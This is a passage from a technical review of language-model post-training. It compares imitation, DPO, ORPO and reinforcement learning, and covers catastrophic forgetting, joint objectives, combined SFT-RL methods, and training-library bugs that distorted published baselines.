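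Lambert explains the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. Imitation has to give probability to everything in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement can concentrate on good answers the model already gives some probability. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a simple distribution that has one hump for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation took probability away from the old hump to cover the new target, losing 12% of the overlap with old knowledge. Reinforcement mostly moved the new hump and left the old one alone. But when the distribution had only one hump, reinforcement lost slightly more than imitation, 70% against 64%, so its advantage depends on the model already having some probability near the new answers.

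### How much of the damage comes from the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the idea that imitation forgets because its data are off-policy in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on tool use with two groups of settings. Training with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older skills. They also revisited the Llama experiment in which Chen and colleagues saw the worst forgetting from imitation. With different settings, imitation matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting.

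Teams usually choose training settings by the new task's score, which can lead them to overlook settings that gain slightly less on that task but lose much less on old ones. On chemistry questions, settings chosen this way scored 2.2 points higher on the new task and 7.1 points lower on the old tasks than settings chosen by the sum of the changes in new-task and old-task scores.

Joshi and colleagues also compared imitation with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that can see the demonstration. When both methods were tuned for learning and retention, they did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while imitation gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. So on-policy training keeps some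 advantage, but it's smaller and less consistent than the earlier comparisons suggested.

Poor training settings are a less convincing explanation for the results in *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many runs. They could matter more in Zhang, Basirat and Elliott's *CROCO* (2026), which trained models of 3 and 9 billion parameters in seven languages. Imitating machine-translated demonstrations lowered average scores by up to 11.3 points, while DPO on the models' own answers lowered them by at most 1.3. But the learning rate for imitation was 40 times the rate for DPO. The smaller model lost up to 10.6 points even when it imitated its own highest-scoring answers, so off-policy data can't be the whole cause.

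These results also support the usual practice of putting on-policy training last. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction following in models that had already imitated DeepSeek-R1. Adding demonstrations after preference training requires more care. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces forgetting between imitation stages by having the latest model answer some old prompts and mixing its good answers into the new demonstrations.

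### Telling forgetting from a change of style

A team can look for forgetting by taking three measurements before and after every stage:

1. The imitation loss on demonstrations that the model has never trained on.
2. Comparison accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model has moved towards the preferred answer. The reference has to be the same model every time, preferably the original one. If it changes between stages, the results aren't comparable.
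3. Scores on tasks that the earlier stages were supposed to teach, as well as a few general skills.

The combination is more useful than any one of them:

| Stage just finished | Imitation loss | Comparison accuracy | Task scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or reinforcement | Up | Up | Steady or up | A change of style, probably intended |
| Preference or reinforcement | Up | Up | Down | Forgetting of skills, or answers in a format the test can't read |
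| Preference or reinforcement | Up | Steady or down | Down | A failed run that damaged the model generally |
| Imitation | Down | Down | Steady or up | Weaker preferences, or a new style unlike either answer in the pairs |
| Imitation | Down | Down | Down | Forgetting of both preferences and skills |

These readings are rules of thumb, and no experiment has tested the whole table. The numbers in the fourth row aren't enough to reach a conclusion, so people should also compare new answers from the models before and after the stage.

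Suppose reinforcement learning makes the model write the poem about elements in free verse instead of rhyming couplets. The imitation loss rises, but annotators prefer the new poems and all ten elements are still there, so only the style has changed. If boron disappears, the team should ask the model for a plain list of the first ten elements. A correct list means the model still has the knowledge but no longer uses it reliably in poems, while a list without boron suggests that the model has lost some of the knowledge itself.

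*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) applies a similar distinction across 28 benchmarks, separating what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows formats and instructions. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored slightly higher on a knowledge test (up 0.4%) and on IFEval (up 0.7%), but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Across seven models, imitation caused the most damage and DPO caused less. DPO after imitation even recovered some of the lost abilities, the opposite of what the simple example with $t$ would suggest.

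In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the losses were in tests that required a written answer, such as coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A team that sees this pattern can repeat a failed test with clearer format instructions or as multiple choice. If the score recovers, the model probably still has the knowledge but has trouble producing it in the required form.

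The team should also compare results question by question. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly before a stage and 390 after it. If it lost ten questions and gained none, the drop is unlikely to be chance. If it lost 60 and gained 50, the net drop could easily be chance, but 60 questions still went from right to wrong. If the test samples the model's answers at random, running the unchanged model twice shows how many answers switch without any training.

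Running a full set of tests after every training run can be expensive. Joshi and colleagues found that three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led them to choose the same settings as testing all nine of their skill categories. They also looked for a warning sign that didn't require testing old skills, but neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes provided one. The KL divergence used in *RL's Razor* is a better candidate. To estimate it, a team can have the original model answer a few hundred of the new prompts once, then check how much less likely those answers become as training proceeds.

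If the measurements suggest forgetting, the easiest response is to repeat the stage with settings that change the model less. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and a moderate learning rate, then lowering the rate if the older skills drop by more than 2 points and raising it if they don't. When they applied this search to their existing results, it needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the bar exam. Training for fewer passes is less likely to help, because the worst forgetting in their experiments began early in the stage.

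## Training on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time

A team can also limit forgetting by continuing to train on demonstrations while the model learns from comparisons or rewards. A joint objective combines both in one loss and a single training stage, and its main setting is the weight on each part. Tuning this weight takes extra training runs but no extra data, so it costs less than tuning the imitation share.

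### Pretraining text in the reinforcement stage

An early and simple version comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the quantity that reinforcement training tries to make large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

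The first part of the objective is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. The second part, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$, rises when the model gives more probability to text $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, or about two million examples for 256,000 answers.

This text needs no labels, so the extra term adds nothing to the data budget. The term protects skills learned in pretraining, such as reading comprehension. To protect what the model learned in the imitation stage, a team would have to use demonstrations in the extra term instead.

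### An imitation term in DPO

With comparisons, the usual approach is to imitate the preferred answer while running DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss requires only comparisons, and the weight $\alpha$ takes the place of the imitation share. The term addresses a weakness described in the first section: the DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers outside the comparison, which may be worse than either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with a DPO variant plus an imitation term, and the likelihood of the preferred answers mostly did not fall. Every run included the term, so the same might have happened without it.

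*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the imitation term. A limited set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, and a model trained to maximize one of them may exploit its errors. The paper therefore trains the model against a reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but favours a baseline's answers over the model's. The resulting loss combines DPO with imitation of the baseline's answers. By this argument, the imitation term should matter most when a team has few comparisons.

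Published weights are hard to reuse because the right value depends on whether the imitation loss is summed or averaged over tokens. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and found 0.03 best on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with GPT-4's own. At 0.5, the weighted imitation loss and the DPO loss were about equal at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the imitation loss before weighting must have been about 1.4, which is plausible only as an average per token. Summed over a 300-token answer, it would be about 420, and even a weight of 0.03 would make the imitation term 18 times as large as the DPO loss. A team copying a weight should first check which version the paper used.

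According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), giving the imitation loss enough weight to fix DPO's weakness lets imitation dominate the updates. One reason is that DPO's push on the preferred answer's log-probability weakens during training. With $\beta=0.1$, its strength is 0.05 at the start and 0.012 once the scaled gap between the answers reaches 2. The push from a summed imitation loss stays equal to its weight, $\alpha$, throughout. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the two pushes are equal at the start, but imitation's is about four times as strong by the time the gap reaches 2.

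The imitation term can still protect older skills. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO alone lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by 2.8 points, from 64.9. DPO with imitation raised the average by 3.9 points and improved all seven scores. These tests don't measure whether people would prefer the model's answers, which is what teams collect comparisons to improve.

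### How ORPO uses one comparison for two jobs

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, removed both the separate imitation stage and the reference model. They had trained a 350-million-parameter model to imitate only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), therefore adds a mild penalty on rejected answers to the imitation loss:

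$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a length-normalized probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If each token of a 50-token poem has a probability of 0.4, then $P_\theta$ is 0.4, although the probability of the whole poem is only about $10^{-20}$. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable in the loss.

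Suppose the preferred answer has a length-normalized probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.3. Their odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, so the odds ratio is 1.56. The preference term is then $-\log\sigma(\log 1.56)\approx0.50$, and the imitation term is $-\log 0.4\approx0.92$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 0.97, and the imitation term makes up 95% of it.

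The gradients are similarly lopsided. In this example, they push the preferred answer up about 19 times as strongly as they push the rejected one down. With $\lambda=1$, the ratio falls to 3. DPO pushes equally hard in both directions, so ORPO with a small $\lambda$ is much closer to imitation than DPO is.

ORPO also uses the preferred answer in each comparison as a demonstration, so separate demonstrations are optional, and $\lambda$ replaces the imitation share as the way to balance imitation against preference learning. At $0.67 each, a $10,000 budget buys about 14,900 comparisons and therefore 14,900 answers to imitate. But those answers have to contain what an imitation stage would have taught. If both poems in a comparison are about the chemical elements and omit boron, ORPO trains the model to imitate a poem without boron.

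Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback, whose answers are machine-written. The resulting model scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 12.2% when trained on a cleaned version of the data. Zephyr β, a Mistral model trained in separate imitation and DPO stages, scored 11.0%. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so ORPO roughly matched the two-stage model without the separate demonstrations used to train Zephyr.

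Their own two-stage baselines were less convincing, because Llama 2 7B produced answers they couldn't evaluate, both after imitation and again after DPO. Two-stage training had worked for many other teams, so those runs probably had poor settings.

### Choosing which loss to train at each step

A team that has bought separate demonstrations can minimize a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

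*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) tests a similar sum of losses as a baseline, applying DPO to 1% of UltraFeedback's comparisons and imitation to separate answers that nobody had compared. This suits a team with many answers and few judgements, but it treats every unjudged answer as a good one. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) adds an imitation loss to DPO because its reasoning model had lost earlier skills when training switched from imitation to DPO.

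The plain weighted sum is slow because every update has to process both kinds of data. For Llama 3 8B, Fernando and colleagues found that it took up to 58% longer than two-stage training. Their method ALRIGHT avoids most of this cost by processing one kind at a time:

1. Choose DPO with probability $\lambda$, and imitation otherwise.
2. Draw a batch of comparisons or demonstrations to match.
3. Update the model on that loss alone.

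With $\lambda=0.75$, about three updates in four use comparisons. On average, the updates point in the same direction as those of the weighted sum. Fernando and colleagues proved that after $T$ updates, the expected gap between the model's weighted loss and the lowest possible one is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. That fraction approaches zero slowly, falling from 0.092 after 10,000 updates to 0.014 after a million. In their example, two-stage training never closes the gap. This proof uses the same simplified model, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better answers.

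MAXRIGHT, their more adaptive method, replaces the random choice with a measurement:

1. Train separately on each loss to estimate its lowest achievable value, $f^*_{\text{DPO}}$ or $f^*_{\text{SFT}}$.
2. During joint training, compute the weighted gaps $\lambda(f_{\text{DPO}}-f^*_{\text{DPO}})$ and $(1-\lambda)(f_{\text{SFT}}-f^*_{\text{SFT}})$ on a batch of each kind.
3. Update the model on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap.

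Suppose the DPO loss is 0.60 and its best value is 0.35, while the imitation loss is 1.30 and its best value is 1.15. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weighted gaps are 0.125 for DPO and 0.075 for imitation, so the next update uses comparisons. With $\lambda=0.25$, the gaps are 0.063 and 0.113, so the next update uses demonstrations.

Measuring both losses at every step would bring back much of the extra computation. In the main experiments, MAXRIGHT measured them only every ten steps and used the most recent values in between. With 1,000 steps between measurements, a small model swung back and forth between the two objectives, much as it would in repeated rounds of two-stage training.

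### The results on Llama 3 8B

Fernando and colleagues compared the methods using demonstrations written by GPT-4 and human-judged comparisons from HH-RLHF. Each two-stage run divided four passes between imitation and DPO, with three, two or one going to imitation. The table matches these runs with values of $\lambda$. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to the dataset's preferred answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

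| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Weighted sum | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

The win rates are 57 to 66% for two-stage training and 84 to 88% for ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT. Nearly all are multiples of 1/640, which suggests about 640 test prompts and a standard error below 2 points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The differences on MMLU are small and mixed. ALRIGHT ranges from 0.1 points below two-stage training to 2.8 above, and MAXRIGHT from 0.8 below to 1.6 above. The plain weighted sum also does well, so most of the improvement in win rate seems to come from training on both kinds of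 data together, however they are combined.

### How fair the comparison was

Poor tuning might explain the two-stage baseline's low scores. Every stage used the same learning rate, although DPO normally needs a lower one than imitation. The joint runs also had a rule for stopping early, based on an earlier ALRIGHT run, but the two-stage runs had none. An unusual order doesn't explain the low scores, because the baseline used the usual one, imitation and then DPO. Fernando and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds.

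The sample answers suggest that the DPO stage was too strong. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the two-stage model began, "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The ALRIGHT model gave an ordinary list of lures, hooks, sinkers and line. A lower learning rate in the DPO stage might have preserved more of the GPT-4 style the model learned from demonstrations.

The win rate also favours models that keep this style, because many of the HH-RLHF answers they are judged against are poor. One recommends punishing children who don't cooperate. A model trained only to imitate GPT-4 might beat such answers most of the time, but the evaluation included no imitation-only model, so it doesn't show how much training on comparisons contributed to the 84 to 88% win rate.

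Joint training also took more than one stage. DPO needs a reference model, which Fernando and colleagues trained by imitation for four passes through 24,000 demonstrations. MAXRIGHT also needed the two separate runs to estimate the best losses. The reported runtimes show little or no extra time for ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT, but they don't appear to include this preparation.

A more informative experiment would add an imitation-only model and a two-stage run that uses a tenth of the learning rate for DPO. Without them, the results are good evidence that joint training can prevent the damage done by a badly tuned DPO stage, but weak evidence that it beats two-stage training when DPO is well tuned.

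### Evidence for separate stages

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned the two-stage runs more carefully and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's preferred answers for imitation, so the two-stage runs had no extra data. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts.

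| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Imitation, then full ORPO | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Imitation, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving imitation into its own stage raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by more than nine points. The gain disappeared when the second stage kept the imitation term, so that term is the most likely cause of the low scores. Imitation alone scored only 6.7, so most of the improvement came from the preference term, and continued imitation seems to have kept the model's answers too close to those in the dataset.

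Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best one-stage ORPO results with the largest $\lambda$ and the largest learning rate they tried, so larger values might have narrowed the gap. The amount of training was similar, since the one-stage runs could make two passes through the data and the two-stage runs made one pass in each stage.

They also tested how large the separate imitation stage has to be, using up to 207,865 machine-written conversations as demonstrations. With all eight preference methods tested, models that had imitated only 5 to 10% of the conversations (roughly 10,000 to 21,000) reached at least 95% of the full set's score after preference training. A team can therefore keep a separate imitation stage without spending most of its budget on demonstrations.

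ORPO did better in Li's experiments on grade-school mathematics, where it had the highest average of 20 preference losses over five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It scored 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for 19 comparisons with DPO. Imitation alone scored 54.4% in the same study, so ORPO's lead over DPO may come mostly from its imitation term. Li used each method's published default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

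In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), imitation was again enough. The task was to fill gaps in computer code, and the rejected answers were plausible mistakes written by strong models. Training on both preferred and rejected answers with ORPO scored about the same as imitating the preferred answers alone. DPO on the same pairs failed badly, partly because it encouraged the model to keep writing past the end of the gap. A team with a similar task should therefore try imitation before paying for comparisons.

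These results disagree less than they seem to. An imitation term keeps the model's outputs close to particular answers. This helps when those answers are the target, as in code with one right completion, or when DPO would otherwise damage useful skills. It hurts when preference training could lead the model to produce better answers than the ones it imitates, as was apparently the case on AlpacaEval 2.

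### What the weight leaves undecided

When demonstrations and comparisons are separate datasets, $\lambda$ controls how much the model trains on each, but the team still has to decide how much of each to buy. Suppose a team has 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons, and runs ALRIGHT for 2,000 updates of ten examples each. At $\lambda=0.75$, the model makes two passes through both datasets. At $\lambda=0.5$, it makes four passes through the demonstrations and only 1.3 through the comparisons. Lowering $\lambda$ repeats the demonstrations more often, and the experiments on stopping imitation suggest that repeated demonstrations are a poor substitute for new ones.

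The mix of training examples also depends on batch sizes. Fernando and colleagues list batches of 16 demonstrations and 4 comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model. With these batches and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, 80% of the examples the model processes are demonstrations. A team should therefore report the number of passes through each dataset along with $\lambda$.

The advantage of a weight is that a team can change it after buying the data. At Wang and colleagues' estimated computing price for DPO, one pass through 10,000 examples costs about $3, so trying five weights would cost about $15. Trying five splits at full size would require roughly twice the data budget.

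A team with comparisons but no demonstrations can use the preferred answers twice without a joint loss, by first fine-tuning on them and then training on the comparisons, as in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). Gorbatovski and colleagues' results favour this two-stage approach over one-stage ORPO if the preferred answers are good enough to imitate. ORPO still saves memory and a training run because it needs no reference model, but those savings are small compared with the cost of human data.

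Joint training is more useful when a team adds new demonstrations to a model that has already had preference training, which is the case Fernando and colleagues' theorem describes. If the team still has the old comparisons, it can use ALRIGHT to mix them into the new stage without collecting more data.

For a new model, the team can start with two stages and a low learning rate for DPO. If DPO then damages skills that the demonstrations taught, the team can repeat the DPO stage with a small imitation term, starting with a weight near 0.03 if the term is averaged per token. It should keep the term only if the lost skills return and people still prefer the new answers to those of the imitation-trained model.

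## Combined imitation and reinforcement training against the two-stage baseline

A team can also combine demonstrations with reinforcement in a single stage. In 2025, several groups reported that this worked better for mathematics than imitation followed by reinforcement. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that software bugs had weakened the imitation stage in some of these comparisons. Their corrected two-stage model scored higher on mathematics than any combined method they considered.

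### How the combined methods use demonstrations

The case for combining imitation and reinforcement is strongest on problems too hard for the model, where a demonstration can supply the correct answer that GRPO needs. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems. The reward on the hard set collapsed to zero with ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily with LUFFY, their combined method.

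LUFFY groups one DeepSeek-R1 solution, used as a demonstration, with seven of the model's own answers. It calculates each advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's answers fail, the average reward is 0.125, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failed answer gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't imitate the demonstration.

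By itself, this rule mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely. A demonstration token with a probability of 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01. Yan and colleagues therefore replace each probability $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which makes the two weights nearly equal, at 0.090 and 0.083.

SRFT, by Fu and colleagues, adds an ordinary imitation loss to a term like LUFFY's. The weight on that loss is $0.5e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The model therefore imitates less when its entropy is higher, with the weight falling from 0.5 at an entropy of 0 to 0.18 at an entropy of 1.

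HPT chooses between imitation and reinforcement for each problem. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, have the model write eight answers. For Qwen, they use essentially the same rule as in the interleaved run on image questions, imitating the demonstration only if all eight fail. For Llama, they also imitate it when one or two answers are right. (Some papers call this method UPT.)

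*Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Prefix-RFT, in which the model continues the opening of a demonstration. The completed answer is grouped with seven that the model writes from scratch, and a good score makes the model more likely to produce the demonstration's opening as well as its own continuation. The openings tend to get shorter as training goes on, and only the 20% of their tokens where the model's predictions are least certain affect the update.

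ReLIFT, from *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025), sets aside the hardest problems that come up during reinforcement learning. Only these problems need demonstrations, and once enough of them have demonstrations to fill a batch, the model takes an imitation step.

All five methods used about 46,000 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions, and their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 on six mathematics tests for LUFFY, against 48.2 for two-stage training. Lv and colleagues reported 52.7 for HPT and 46.5 for two-stage training. Huang and colleagues reported 51.8 for Prefix-RFT and used the same two-stage score as Yan and colleagues, 48.2. Fu and colleagues reported 59.5 for SRFT and 54.5 for two-stage training on five tests.

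### Two bugs in the imitation stage

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. A batch of 64 long solutions may not fit in a GPU's memory, so the software processes it in smaller pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. To save more memory, a team can move the optimizer, which calculates the update, from the GPU to the computer's main processor. With that setting, DeepSpeed passed the optimizer only the gradients from the first piece. If a batch had eight equal pieces, the model learned from an eighth of its demonstrations. No error message appeared.

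The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and affected tools built on it, including OpenRLHF, which Yan and colleagues used for their imitation baseline. The combined methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the bug lowered only the baselines.

The second bug was an error in averaging the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average over all the tokens is

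$$\frac{100\times 2.0+900\times 1.0}{1000}=1.1$$

OpenRLHF instead averaged the two averages, which gives $(2.0+1.0)/2=1.5$. Each token in the short piece then counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The same error occurs when a batch is split across several GPUs. Averaging this way is harmless in pretraining because developers usually pack the same number of tokens into every piece, but demonstrations vary in length.

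Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version with three random seeds. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| Imitation training | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate run in verl | 53.8 |

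The close match with verl is good evidence that the corrected software works as intended. But the bugs may not fully explain why the published baseline is weak. On these six tests, Yan and colleagues' imitation model averages 44.4, about four points below the version with both bugs. The amount of lost data depends on how the software divides each batch, so different hardware could explain the remaining gap.

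SRFT's imitation baseline had a different problem. Fu and colleagues trained it with one-tenth of the other groups' learning rate and twice their batch size. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the other groups' settings. They couldn't fully check the HPT and ReLIFT baselines because the published descriptions leave out necessary details.

DeepSpeed has since adopted the correction. Teams that used an affected version with the optimizer moved off the GPU should update DeepSpeed and repeat the imitation stage, even if they are not interested in combined methods.

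### The corrected scores

The next table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and on five of those tests for Llama 3.1 8B. The "other subjects" column averages scores on MMLU-Pro and two science tests, ARC-C and GPQA-Diamond.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
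| Two stages, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Two stages, shorter reinforcement | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY, repeated | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, repeated | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |

Two-stage training leads the best combined method in mathematics by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Nearly all the improvement over the two-stage score for Qwen in the runs by Yan and colleagues comes from the imitation stage, which scored 8.1 points higher. Reinforcement then added 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 in the earlier runs.

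The gap is much larger for Llama, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. In 500 steps, LUFFY and ReLIFT never got more than 30% of their training answers right, about half the imitation-trained model's accuracy at the start of reinforcement training. The simpler prompt used in the published Llama runs doesn't explain the difference, because LUFFY averaged 15.8 on the five tests in its published run and 14.4 when Limozin and colleagues repeated it with the longer prompt.

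They repeated only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY run for Qwen scored 3.8 points below the published 50.1, so they may not have reproduced the method perfectly. But even the published score is below that of corrected imitation alone.

### The cost of each run

Yan and colleagues had also presented LUFFY as more efficient, since it took 59% of the GPU time of their two-stage run. Models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 write long answers, which slows the reinforcement stage.

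Limozin and colleagues reduced the compute required by cutting reinforcement training from 500 steps to 50 and raising its learning rate fivefold. They estimate this run took 36 exaFLOPs, compared with 67 for LUFFY and 88 for ReLIFT. It scored 55.6 in mathematics, still ahead of every combined method.

The full run that scored 57.0 took about 140 exaFLOPs by the same estimation method, roughly twice as much as LUFFY. The 50-step run is therefore better evidence that two-stage training uses computation efficiently.

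### Where combined methods did better

SRFT stayed ahead of the corrected two-stage model on other subjects, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. Nearly three-quarters of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the scores were 46.4 and 40.6. The test has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version of SRFT because the official code wasn't public, and their version scored only 36.8 on the same test.

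Yan and colleagues reported a longer LUFFY run that provides further evidence for combined training, but Limozin and colleagues left it out of their comparison. The run used the same GPU time as Yan and colleagues' two-stage run and scored 61.8 on subjects other than mathematics, although it gained only 0.3 points in mathematics over the shorter LUFFY run. A team that cares about subjects missing from its training data therefore has some reason to try a combined method, even though two-stage training did better in mathematics.

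The evidence from programming is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on demonstrations written by GPT-5.4 and tested it on short coding tasks. On one test, Prefix-RFT solved 64.0% of the tasks, reinforcement alone 61.3% and two-stage training 50.0%. But imitation alone cut the model's score from 35.9% to 6.3%, which suggests a fault in the imitation stage or in the answer format. The two-stage model had to recover from this drop before it could improve on the original model.

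The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 includes these coding results but still compares Prefix-RFT with the old two-stage mathematics score of 48.2.

### Much more data for imitation

Ding and colleagues compared the approaches on the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B, giving imitation far more demonstrations. Imitation alone peaked at 76.9, and adding reinforcement raised the score to 78.1. The estimated ceilings were 74.3 for reinforcement alone and 72.7 for LUFFY. (The ceilings of up to 84.0 discussed earlier came from a stronger reinforcement method.)

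The imitation stage used 889,000 demonstrations, while the combined methods used about 37,000. It also used far more computation, over 1,000 exaFLOPs before reinforcement began. Within the first 25 exaFLOPs, LUFFY, Prefix-RFT and ordinary reinforcement all reached scores of about 71.5, ahead of imitation at 69.8. The result therefore supports a long imitation stage for a team with plenty of data and computation, but not for one that has to stop early.

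Ding and colleagues also ran the combined methods with access to the full set of 889,000 demonstrations. LUFFY's ceiling fell slightly, to about 71, while HPT improved from 60.0 to 68.6. But these runs stopped after 400 steps with batches of 64, so they used at most 25,600 demonstrations, less than 3% of the set. The scores appeared to level off early, but the experiment doesn't show how the combined methods would perform after training on the whole set.

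The reinforcement method also made a large difference. Using a better version with more prompts raised the estimated ceiling for reinforcement alone from 74.3 to 77.3. That gain is larger than the gap between reinforcement and LUFFY in the main comparison, so different settings could easily change which of the two ranks higher.

The performance of the combined methods depended on the starting model. HPT and LUFFY learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which had extra mathematics in its pretraining, but HPT did worse than GRPO on the general-purpose model.

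A team could also train by imitation first and then use a combined method instead of ordinary reinforcement. Limozin and colleagues didn't test this, but Ding and colleagues did, and ordinary reinforcement gave the best result. It worked when they removed prompts whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, but without that filter, GRPO collapsed in one experiment. SRFT, a combined method, also failed to train stably when it started from an imitation-trained model.

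### When demonstrations are scarce

Tens of thousands of machine-written solutions are cheap, but a team that pays people to write them may have only a few hundred. Huang and colleagues tested Prefix-RFT with smaller sets of demonstrations on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The model averaged 37.6 with 450 demonstrations, 40.8 with 4,500 and 41.1 with the full set, compared with 30.0 for reinforcement learning alone.

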